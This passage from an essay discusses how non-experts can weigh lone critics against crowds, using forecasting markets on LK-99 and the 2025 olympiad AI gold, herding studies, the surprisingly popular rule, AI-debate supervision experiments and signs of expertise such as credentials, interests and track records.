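A non-expert may be able to use the dates and wording of posts to learn something about who copied whom, without understanding software security. If a company's embargo led several reviewers to publish in the same hour, they probably hadn't read one another's reviews, although the company still chose them. A reviewer who describes a flaw that nobody else mentions has evidently used the model, while one who repeats the announcement's phrasing may not have. Outsiders can often see that ten people posted within an hour of a famous researcher and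 used his words, although Levy is right that they cannot judge how much a biologist ought to rely on her colleagues.

In the model, commentators can only vote, but real ones can also explain themselves. If all ten had published their test results, a reader who could interpret them would see every signal, and a wrong cascade could not survive for long. The critic in this example did publish hers, so the other commentators can now run her tests themselves. If three of them do so independently and get the same result, that is stronger evidence for a non-expert than the ten original endorsements.

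## Lone skeptics and crowds on forecasting platforms

The ten commentators could only endorse or reject the claim, so nobody could see how sure any of them was. On forecasting platforms, people enter a probability or stake money, and the platform combines their entries into one public figure. This aggregate forecast seems ideal to compare with a lone critic's view, though how far the critic's own entry can move it depends on how the platform combines the entries.

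### How a platform produces one number

Two physicists founded Metaculus in 2015. Its forecasters enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, without betting money. The headline figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight (Spiro, 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*).

Suppose five people give a claim probabilities of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. Ignoring the extra weight for recent forecasts, the median is 70%. If the person at 80% then tests the claim and drops to 5%, the median falls to 65%, the same as if she had dropped only to 60%. Using the median limits the influence of cranks, but it also discards most of what a well-informed skeptic has to add.

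Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold are prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Anyone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain by buying at less than 70 cents, so the price serves as a probability. A skeptic can buy the opposite share, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Polymarket trades in cryptocurrency. *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, a 2024 essay, describes Kalshi as federally regulated in the US and Manifold as using play money.

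Some markets use a program that always offers to trade and changes its price after each purchase. Under one standard formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, pushing the price down from *p* to *q* costs *b* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *b* is a number the operator chooses. If *b* is $100, a skeptic can push the price from 70% to 50% for about $34, and her shares will pay about $85 if she is right. If *b* is $10,000, the same push costs about $3,400. When *b* is small, one person can set the price until somebody bets against her. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets with this formula still forecast more accurately than markets where people trade only with one another, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

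On Metaculus, a forecast from someone who spent a month testing a claim counts about as much as one from someone who glanced at the headline. In a prediction market, a person's influence depends on how much they are willing and able to bet. Because a larger bet can show stronger evidence, the cascades that form when people can only say yes or no should be rarer in markets, though people with no evidence can also bet a lot.

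### LK-99

In late July 2023, Korean researchers posted a paper claiming that the compound LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and all the accepted ones need very low temperatures or very high pressure. A video of a small floating rock spread around the world, and laboratories rushed to make the material.

On 31 July, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* that two markets with more than 2,000 traders were within one percentage point of each other, which he took as a sign that they were working properly. Metaculus's forecast was much lower, probably because its question was whether the first attempt to replicate the result would succeed, while the other two counted any successful attempt.

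Prices later peaked in the 40s on Manifold and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi. By 28 August, after replication attempts failed, they had fallen to between 5% and 10%. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) ended with about 6,600 traders and resolved "no" on 2 January 2025.

Alexander had changed his mind about the markets by then. "I claim they were dumb," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023). The best physicists he knew had been very skeptical, so he thought prices had followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. On Manifold, the biggest bets on "no" came from superforecasters, people high on the site's leaderboards and well-known writers on forecasting, while the biggest bets on "yes" came from people he had never heard of. In his view, there wasn't enough "smart money"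 to outweigh people who wanted the exciting story to be true. He had made $30 on a $100 bet on Kalshi and would have bet more, but moving money into his account took too long.

A Manifold employee who posts as akrolsmir mostly agreed. He had made the largest profit on the site's main LK-99 market, about $2,000, and called its price consistently overoptimistic. Twice as many people had bet on "yes" as on "no", but the "no" bettors had each staked about three times as much. If the price roughly follows the money, two parts "yes" to three parts "no" gives a price of 40%, and the actual price was below that most of the time. A simple vote would have given 67%. So the skeptics partly corrected the crowd's enthusiasm.

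The rival view is that the prices did what they should. Erik Hoel's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, used the episode to argue against prediction markets, and several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that people should expect a market to correct a spike quickly, as this one had, but not to prevent it. Another thought hindsight made the case look clearer than it was. He wrote that many experts had found the claim plausible and that teams all over China had raced to replicate it.

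The outcome alone doesn't show that the price was too high, since an event with a 45% chance fails to happen more than half the time. Alexander has to show that people could have known at the time that it was too high. His list of bettors is decent evidence of that, though he compiled it after the price had collapsed, when some people on the leaderboards may have owed their places partly to this market. But Peter Wildeford, one of the "no" bettors, had already done well in a separate forecasting contest.

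The race to replicate is weaker evidence that the claim was true than it seems, because a room-temperature superconductor would be so valuable that a laboratory might sensibly spend two weeks testing a claim with a 3% chance of being true.

Polymarket's question, which Scrapbox's *Polymarket* reproduces, required two independent replications by the end of 2023. Manifold's allowed a year longer and required only one convincing demonstration. Polymarket's price should therefore have been lower, but it peaked at least as high. Many buyers were probably betting based on the video of the rock without reading the conditions.

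Alexander is probably right about the peak, and his critics are right that the error was short-lived. Anyone who consulted a market in early August saw a price shaped by the same excited posts they were reading. The agreement between the two markets was also less reassuring than he first thought, since traders on both were watching the same video.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the largest "no" bettors, explained in *My current LK99 questions* that he had first bet on nontechnical grounds. Prices jumped after a theorist's calculation seemed to support the claim, then fell back. Yudkowsky wondered whether physicists could find a similar calculation for almost any material with odd magnetic or electrical behavior. If they could, the calculation had a likelihood ratio close to one and the price should barely have moved. A rise from 30% to 50% is justified only if the calculation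 was about 2.3 times as likely for a real superconductor as for a material that wasn't one.

### A gold medal at the 2025 mathematics olympiad

The skeptics of LK-99 were right, and the market price was too high. Two years later, the market price on another question fell too low while an entirely accurate piece of skepticism was circulating.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* let traders bet on whether any AI would reach a gold-medal score in 2025 under the students' time limits. The price was 77% by the end of January, with only 52 traders. It was 51% by 24 May and 38% by 9 July, when the market had 318 traders. An older and much larger Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, grew out of a 2022 disagreement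 in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an olympiad gold by 2025 an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. That market had about 2,900 traders and was at 45% by 12 July.

Students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, and the website MathArena then ran publicly available models on the new problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned a little under a third of the points, while a gold medal required five sixths. By one trader's later account, the odds of an AI gold medal fell from about 50% a week before the first one was announced to about 26% shortly before the announcement.

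Much of the decline came too early for MathArena to have caused it, since the price had lost 39 points before anyone sat the exam. An earlier test can't explain much of that early drop either. In late March, researchers reported that leading models scored under 5% on the US national olympiad, which is about as hard. The order of the comments on Manifold suggests that the price was still around 70% after a trader posted that result. Scores then improved quickly while the price fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 25% on the same exam in early April, and in May Google reported about 49% for an unreleased version called Deep Think. Some traders thought that no laboratory would bother to enter, and the laboratories' silence gave them no reason to change their minds. The market had also grown from 52 traders to more than 300, and the newcomers may have been more doubtful.

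A rough calculation separates the effect of the test from the effect of the silence in the last week. At the start of July, Manifold put the chance of a gold by any AI at 44%. A Manifold market with only nine traders, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, put the chance of a gold by an already published model at 12%. If both were right, there was a 32% chance that only an unpublished system would succeed. Once people knew that the published models had failed, the chance of a gold was 32% divided by the remaining 88%, or 36%. The same calculation lowers the mid-July figure from 50% to 43%.

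So the test justified a fall of about 7 points, but the price fell by about 24. Traders may have lowered it a little further because the public models did so badly. Most of the rest probably came from the lack of news, which is also how the trader who recalled the two prices explained it. A lack of news is evidence only if a laboratory with a gold-medal result might have announced it by then. For the lack of news alone to lower the price from 43% to 26%, traders had to believe that the chance of such an announcement was 54%.

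That belief was reasonable but wrong. OpenAI waited for the closing ceremony and announced its gold on Saturday 19 July. Willison (2025) quoted one of the company's researchers saying the result had surprised many of his colleagues. On Monday, Google announced the same score, 35 out of 42, on the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Demis Hassabis said Google had held its result back because the olympiad's board had asked laboratories to wait.

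MathArena's result was correct throughout. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved "no" on 29 July, and its creator cited MathArena. A trader objected that researchers had since gotten a gold-level performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and offered to pay "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same method worked on the 2026 problems.

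Anyone who took the result as a forecast about the laboratories made the same mistake as those who let Thomas Bloom's correction make them doubt AI in mathematics generally. They could also have read the result more closely. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given several attempts, had solved the hardest of the five problems the laboratories' systems later solved and had come fairly close on two more. MathArena had also said that models might soon fix what it called relatively minor logical issues. Epoch AI thinks the golds mainly showed greater reliability, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already sometimes solve. The sixth problem was extremely hard, and neither laboratory's system solved it.

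Non-experts who looked up the odds on a different site could have been misled. Polymarket had a question about an AI gold in 2025, with about $1 million in trades, but its rules left the decision to two prize bodies. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, requires the system's code to be public before the exam. The last trades listed on the tracking site Struct priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, long after both laboratories had announced their golds. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also covered only open-source systems. On Manifold, a trader had earlier wondered why real-money markets gave 30% when Manifold gave 70%, and another correctly guessed that the questions were probably different.

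### How much forecasters copy one another

Forecasting platforms and markets both show people what others think before they answer, the arrangement that produced wrong majorities in Frey and van de Rijt's experiments. Data from real forecasters are more reassuring, but not completely.

Forecasts on Metaculus stay about as spread out as more people answer a question, whereas they would bunch together if later forecasters mostly copied the crowd. On questions answered with less than a year to go, the middle half of forecasts spans about 22 percentage points when 4 people have answered and 21 points when 32 have, and the median still moves by about 7 points on average between the 16th and 32nd forecaster. These figures rule out herding that grows with the crowd, but they would look much the same if everyone gave the visible median a constant amount of weight from the start. Forecasters do enter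 the exact median suspiciously often, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2022) fits a model to the economic forecasts that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collect from professionals, and estimates that the forecasters put about 19% of their effort into matching one another. If that meant giving the others' forecasts 19% of the weight, an economist who privately expected 4% inflation while everyone else said 2% would publish about 3.6%. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply in the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. Forecasters may have herded less in the crisis because standing apart was less embarrassing, or because they were unsure what the others would say.

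In the same paper's model, strong herding can make public information harmful when experts give only a single number, because everyone crowds around that information. The problem disappears when experts publish a full range of outcomes with probabilities, which reveals more of what each of them believes.

A lone skeptic on Metaculus usually makes little difference to the crowd's accuracy. An analysis in the Metaculus Journal removed one forecaster at a time, recalculated the median and compared the Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the crowd's score by no more than 2%, but one person could shift it by 5–10% even on a question with over a hundred forecasters. Forecasts far from the median mattered little, partly because there were few of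 them and partly because a median doesn't depend on how far away they are.

The analysis also shows that an inaccurate forecast can be useful. If the crowd is at 90% and a skeptic says 5%, she may be badly wrong about the number but right that 90% is too high. Forecasters with poor scores quite often improved the crowd's score. However, the typical user made the crowd's median slightly worse, while the typical forecast made it slightly better, because most of the improvement came from the people who forecast most often. Users tended to move towards the crowd as they gained experience, which could mean that they were getting better at forecasting or that they were conforming.

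The comments on a forecasting question can be a sign that the crowd is wrong. *When Crowds Fail* used comments on a forecasting site to predict the size of the crowd's error. Its model used fourteen features and explained 28.6% of the variation in accuracy on questions it was not trained on. Crowds did worse where people wrote many comments per forecast, swore or used exclamation marks, and slightly better where the language was detached or anxious. The comments may not have caused the errors, since people probably argue most about hard questions. Still, a non-expert can look for these signs without knowing any physics, and the comments on the LK-99 markets contained many exclamation marks.

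A newer worry is that forecasters might all consult the same chatbots. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already closed. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At that correlation, averaging three forecasters reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77)). Checking a critic's claim with three chatbots therefore adds little to checking it with one.

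Spiro then looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have given, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' extra influence was too small to distinguish from chance. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually careful. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Most people who use a chatbot to judge an AI claim have no such record of accuracy, so they may be more easily influenced.

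### Hiding the crowd and choosing the forecasters

The simplest remedy for copying is to hide the crowd's forecast at first. Metaculus does this for an initial period on new questions, so early forecasters have to form their own views. The experiments on social influence suggest this order is right, because groups did better when people answered first and revised afterwards.

A market can't hide its forecast, because nobody can trade without a price. It could run a sealed poll before trading opens and publish the result beside the price. Neither hiding forecasts nor running a sealed poll helps when everyone has watched the same video beforehand. On LK-99, hidden forecasts would have stopped traders from copying the price, but not from following the posts that drove it.

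Another remedy is to listen only to the few people with the best records. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, small groups of forecasters with excellent records did better than larger crowds, both when trading in a market and when entering probabilities in a poll. The two systems were equally good at identifying such forecasters. For LK-99, this would have meant averaging the views of people who had done well on earlier questions, most of whom seem to have been betting on "no". As in Elga's view, a reader has to choose these people before finding out what they think.

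Some forecasters also push the crowd's figure away from 50%, which they call extremising. If several people independently conclude that something is 90% likely, their combined evidence justifies more than 90%. The Metaculus Journal analysis found a slight sign of this effect, as forecasts more confident than the median tended to improve it. But if twenty people say 90% because one famous researcher did, moving to 95% makes any mistake they share worse.

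### The surprisingly popular rule

All these remedies still give the answer favored by a majority, either of the whole crowd or of a smaller group. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, a behavioral scientist at MIT, and two colleagues proposed a method that can pick a minority's answer. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

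In the best-known example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. So nearly everybody predicts a large "yes" vote, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

Suppose 65% of a panel answer yes when asked whether an AI company's new result is original, but the panel's average prediction was that 75% would. "No" has 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%. Because "no" is more popular than predicted, the rule selects it, even though it is the minority answer.

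This works because people's predictions of the vote allow for two possibilities. Suppose a result sounds so impressive that 85% of panelists would call it original if it were, and 65% would even if it weren't. The panelists know these percentages roughly, but not whether the result is original. If they start out thinking originality is 52% likely, those whose own reading favors "yes" raise that to 59% and predict a "yes" vote of about 77%. Those whose reading favors "no" lower it to 32% and predict about 71%. The average prediction is 75%, between the 65% and 85% expected in the two cases. The actual vote is 65%, below the average prediction, so the result isn't original.

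Under a majority vote, 65% counts as support for "yes". The rule instead compares 65% with the share expected for a claim like this, and here 65% is the lowest share the vote would ever produce. The same reasoning applies to the critics mentioned earlier who nearly always turn up, since one objector among a hundred is little evidence against a claim if everyone expected two or three.

Comparing actual with predicted support becomes unreliable when dissent is very rare. If 99 of 100 panelists endorse a claim and the average prediction was 97%, the rule favors the majority's answer. If the average prediction was 99.5%, it favors the lone critic's. Nobody can predict a vote that precisely, so the rule is better suited to a substantial minority than to a single person.

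The rule also needs some people who know the answer and know that others don't, which is less likely when the question is about the future. LK-99 might have been a good candidate, because physicists who doubted the claim could see how excited everybody else was. About two thirds of the traders on Manifold's main market bet on "yes". The rule would have picked "no" if people had expected an even larger share to bet on "yes", but nobody asked them what share they expected.

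Panelists can easily fake their predictions, too. Suppose 40 of the 100 panelists work for the company and claim to expect only 30% of the panel to vote "yes", while the other 60 honestly predict 75%. The average prediction drops to 57%. The actual "yes" vote of 65% is now higher than predicted, so the result counts as original under the rule. Anyone who runs such a panel therefore has to decide who may sit on it before asking either question.

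## Whether non-experts can recognise a reliable critic

A non-expert often has to judge a lone critic from a few posts and a short biography. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could help: the arguments each side makes, how many other experts agree, what people who know the field think of each side (including formal credentials), what each side stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. Levy thinks these signs fail in long-running disputes, but some are easier to assess than others when a claim is new.

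### How the critic argues

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if non-experts cannot check it and exoteric if they can. Most of what matters in a technical argument is esoteric. Suppose a critic writes that a model did well on a coding test only because the questions were in its training data, and the company replies that it had removed them. An accountant can't tell who is right, but she can see whether the company replied, whether the reply dealt with the complaint, and whether the critic answered the reply. Sometimes one side keeps rebutting the other's points while its own go unrebutted. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and thinks it gives her some reason to believe that side knows more.

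Goldman puts less weight on speed and polish in debate, since well-coached witnesses have both. Grundmann, who tested Goldman's signs of expertise one by one, gives almost no weight to debating performance. A quack can answer every objection, and a non-expert would need to be an expert already to tell which answers are good. In online disputes, the last word tends to go to whoever has more free time. A company's lawyers may also stop its engineers from replying, which leaves the critic unanswered whether or not he is right.

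Readers also respond to tone. The psychologist Teresa Amabile studied this in her 1983 paper *Brilliant but Cruel*. According to Clive Thompson's column *A Sad Fact of Life* (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same reviewer, after removing the name and editing each review into a favorable and an unfavorable version. The students thought the writer of the unfavorable versions was more intelligent and competent, but less warm and more cruel. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers seemed more expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful.

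Writers seem to know that negative reviews make them look smart. Thompson also describes an experiment in which the psychologist Bryan Gibson had 117 students watch a short film and review it for a partner. Students told to seem smart wrote much more negative reviews than those told to seem likeable. A scathing post about a new model may therefore show only that its author wants to look smart.

A related belief is that cynics, who think self-interest drives most of what people do, are unusually intelligent. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found this belief in four studies. They also found that, among about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynical people generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability. Doubting an AI claim is different from doubting human nature, but a critic who explains every announcement as a ploy to raise money benefits from the same illusion.

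Being harsh doesn't always make a critic seem more credible. *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) reports twelve studies of consumer reviews, which generally found that people trusted negative reviewers less than positive ones. In one, 347 students gave a one-star reviewer of a blender an average credibility rating of 3.60, and a five-star reviewer 4.31. The difference disappeared when people expected complaints. For batteries and chocolates, the negative reviewer scored 3.94 and the positive one 4.61, but for public parking and the vehicle-licensing office the scores were 4.21 and 4.24.

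Kim and Goodman asked about credibility, which includes trustworthiness, while Amabile asked mainly about intelligence and competence, so both results can be right. People may also expect more criticism in a newspaper's book pages than in blender reviews. If expectations matter this much, the same critic will look like a crank on a forum of AI enthusiasts and like a truth-teller among people who already distrust the companies. Non-experts can partly correct for tone by restating the complaint in one neutral sentence. For example, Bloom's complaint can be restated as "GPT-5 found papers that already existed" without losing any of its content.

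### One adviser or two debaters

AI researchers have tested how much an opponent helps, because they want to know whether people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about long stories the judges had not read. In debates, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short passages from it. In consultancies, the comparison condition, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

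In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after hearing one adviser, and 60% with no help. In both experiments, adding an opponent to the single adviser removed between a third and a half of the judges' mistakes.

Michael and colleagues compared their human debaters with a less skilled AI model and found evidence that greater skill made debates more informative but single advisers more misleading. A lone critic's eloquent essay is therefore a reason for caution if nobody has answered it, but it is much better evidence if equally able opponents have tried to.

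A reader might think a company's claim is 80% likely to be true, then be persuaded by a critic's essay that it is false. If her verdicts after hearing one side are right 74% of the time, she should still think the claim is 58% likely to be true, so the essay alone isn't enough reason to reject it. If she reaches the same verdict after a full exchange between both sides, and such verdicts are right 84% of the time, the figure falls to 43%.

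A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about Covid-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. Debate between two AI advisers again beat advice from a single one, by about 10% overall. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5% for skeptics, who had more to learn.

Hearing both sides did not help in other experiments. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who read arguments for a right and a wrong answer did no better than people who read none, and adding a round of rebuttals didn't change that. Passages from the text itself did help. Judges in the successful experiments could also trust that quotations were genuine. The benefit seems to depend on evidence that neither debater can fake, which in an AI dispute might be a published transcript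 or code that anybody can run.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of questions in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all of them when the adviser's side was assigned at random. Debate also clearly helped compared with letting the judge answer unaided when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the judge lacked skill instead of information. A non-expert reading about software security lacks both skill and information. When the debaters and advisers could choose which answer to defend, as real critics do, judges were still convinced of a wrong answer less often by a debate than by a single adviser.

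The experiments support trusting a lone critic more when the other side has publicly answered his specific points, with evidence readers can look at, and his case has held up. They provide less evidence about a critic who loses such an exchange, because both debaters had read the story. Often only the company has full access to its model, so a critic may lose a point just because he can't run the test that would prove him right.

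### When the better arguer was wrong

On 27 January 2019, two professors discussed nitrogen oxides on a German television talk show. These pollutants had led German cities to consider banning diesel cars. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, thought that air slightly above the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre was harmless. He had argued, in a statement with 113 co-signatories, mostly doctors, that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within months if the official view were right. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann defended the limit. In Grundmann's account, Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and countless studies, and the audience didn't know what to think.

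Wichmann had researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field agreed with him. Köhler ran a hospital and had never studied those effects. Grundmann points out that viewers could have learned this from Wikipedia in a few minutes. In February, the newspaper taz recalculated Köhler's comparison with smokers and found arithmetic errors, which he admitted.

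Köhler came out ahead in the television debate, but his argument failed in writing. A speaker on a live show has only seconds to find the flaw in a striking comparison, so Wichmann could not have redone the sums in time. Disputes about AI often happen in podcasts and on stage, where speakers have the same handicap. A point-by-point exchange helps a non-expert when it is in writing and each side has had time to check the other's figures.

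Even a slow exchange fails if both sides accept the same false premise. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that a molten Earth would have taken roughly 100 million years to cool to its present state. He later cut this to between 20 and 40 million. Many geologists thought the rocks needed far more time, but they could not fault his physics, and for three decades his argument was the stronger one. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the planet could be billions of years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Someone who judged by the quality of the arguments in 1890 would have backed Kelvin, and would have had no sensible way to do better until one technical critic questioned his assumption about heat flow.

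In the reading experiments, the story always contained the right answer, and one debater's job was to find it. Disputes over AI forecasts are more like Kelvin's problem, because the fact that will settle them may still be unknown to both sides.

### Who agrees, and whom reporters quote

News stories often pair one supporter with one critic, which is called false balance when nearly all experts are on one side.

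Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether two quotations could distort people's impression of expert opinion even when they knew exactly how many experts held each view. Participants saw how many critics had reviewed each of ten unnamed films positively, neutrally or negatively, and estimated each film's overall score on a review website. Five of the films had mostly good reviews, and critics were divided over the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

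In all three versions of the study, people who had read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film than people who saw only the counts. The effect was modest in the first two versions, at about a third of a standard deviation, and larger in the third, at 0.59. The third version made people pay attention to the excerpts by asking them to rate each one. With a difference of 0.59, a random person who saw only the counts would distinguish more sharply than a random person who also read the excerpts about two times in three. In the third version, readers of the excerpts also rated the agreement among critics lower, at 2.5 against 3.6.

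Koehler then ran an experiment with 402 participants, using four statements that a panel of economists had voted on. About 90% of the panel had agreed with two of the statements, and the panel was divided on the other two. Reading one comment from each side made participants less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the uncontroversial statements to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about a third less likely to see a consensus.

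One likely reason is that people don't allow for how an example was chosen. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They thought worse of prison guards in general, although they knew he had been picked for his unusual cruelty. Similarly, a reader may know that a reporter went looking for a dissenter and still feel that the experts are split.

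Imundo and Rapp (2021) found the same pattern with climate change. In three experiments, reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared next to it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), an account of the same research, reports that telling readers about the consensus reduced the weight they gave to deniers. Koehler's participants had such information and the quotations still affected them, so providing it probably reduces the distortion without removing it. Some earlier studies that Koehler reviews had less clear results. In one, a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect, and in another, conflicting articles made people more uncertain about one issue and less uncertain about a different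 one.

These experiments treat the expert count as the truth that readers should recover, but a count is weaker evidence when people have copied one another. In October 2025, five OpenAI employees were saying the opposite of what Bloom said. An editor who therefore gave Bloom a sixth of the space would have misled readers more than one who gave the two sides equal space.

Lists of signatures can mislead. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. A reader can check an open letter about AI by looking up twenty signatories at random and seeing how many have worked on the question. This takes about an hour and requires no technical knowledge.

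### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a degree or a professorship as other experts' certification that the person mastered the field's methods. Credentials are easy to observe, but they reflect past competence. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. Grundmann also warns that reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued, even if they disagree with them. Controversial papers attract many citations because people dispute them.

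Goldman separates a field's main questions from secondary ones about what evidence exists and who believes what. Someone can know the secondary questions thoroughly and still be wrong about the main ones. Some AI commentators, for example, have read the literature closely and can report every position fairly, but their own predictions may be no better than anyone else's. They are excellent sources on the dispute, but their knowledge of it doesn't show that they can predict its outcome.

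Many AI claims also combine questions that call for different skills, such as whether a proof is correct and whether the next model will do better. A distinguished critic's expertise on one question often doesn't carry over to another. Before looking at the critic's background, a non-expert can write down which question the critic is answering.

Grundmann thinks the only dependable method is to identify the people science has admitted as members and follow what most of them agree on. He says non-experts should stop relying on science if it stops meeting its own standards, such as open competition and independence from outside interests. Much of the research on the strongest AI models happens inside companies that do not publish how they built them, so his method gives much firmer guidance on published mathematics than on what an unreleased model can do.

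Interests are often the easiest of Goldman's signs to find. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. If 38 of every 100 drugs deserve an unfavorable verdict and company-funded studies give one to only five of those 38, a drug with a favorable company-funded study still has a 35% chance of deserving an unfavorable verdict, barely below the 38% chance before the study. An unfavorable company-funded study would be close to conclusive. The effect of funding may be smaller than these figures suggest, because companies might mainly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

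Staff at AI laboratories often own shares in them, so their praise should be treated like a favorable company-funded study. A critic can have a financial interest too, since subscribers who pay for skepticism may leave if the critic says the latest model is good. Criticism from a rival should be discounted in the same way. Demis Hassabis, for example, runs a competitor of the company whose claim he called embarrassing. Goldman thinks that when both sides have something to gain, comparing their interests is useful only if they clearly differ.

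A statement is often more informative when it goes against the speaker's own interest. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting AI, so his calling the Riemann proof amazing was better evidence than the same words from an Anthropic employee. An employee who publicly calls the company's model unsafe deserves similar attention, although one who has fallen out with the company also has a motive to criticise it.

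Some biases affect a whole field. Goldman notes that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and that novices will struggle to detect the exaggeration. People who build AI systems get more money if the systems seem powerful, and so do many people who study their dangers. So when both groups agree that a model is impressive, a non-expert can't be sure that they have ruled out the less exciting explanation.

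### Past record

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later be one that anyone can check. Hardly anyone alive in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day everybody in the town will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it. Goldman adds that people with proven expertise can then vouch for others, including people they trained.

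Grundmann objects that many fields make few predictions and that laypeople often can't interpret the results. AI is better than most fields in this respect. For example, a prediction that no model will solve an open Erdős problem by the end of next year will be easy to check once that date passes. But a critic who claims only that models don't really understand mathematics has no record to examine, because that claim will never be easy to check.

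Luck is a bigger problem when the predictions are simple. Someone answering ten yes-or-no questions by coin toss has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. Among a thousand commentators who were all guessing, about 55 would do that well, and readers are most likely to hear about those 55. Goldman's best examples, such as working out how to land a spacecraft on the moon, are impressive because there were countless ways to be wrong. "The model will fail on problems that need more than three steps" is a better test of a critic than "the model will disappoint". Few people track such predictions, though some researchers have scored the better-known AI skeptics and forecasters.

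### Readers who can check some things

Goldman's ideal novice knows nothing about the subject but reads all the signs fairly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, argue that real novices differ a great deal. They separate the ability to judge the content of a message, such as whether an argument holds together, from the ability to judge its source, such as whether the speaker has access to the facts or a reason to mislead.

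Some people can judge only the content of a criticism or only its source. A programmer might be able to run a critic's test on a model but dismiss the result because she dislikes the critic's politics. A retired lawyer might not understand the test but still notice that the critic sells a competing product. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo trace failures in judging content mostly to gaps in a person's own reasoning or education, and failures in judging sources mostly to outside pressures such as political polarisation. More technical training would therefore help the programmer little.

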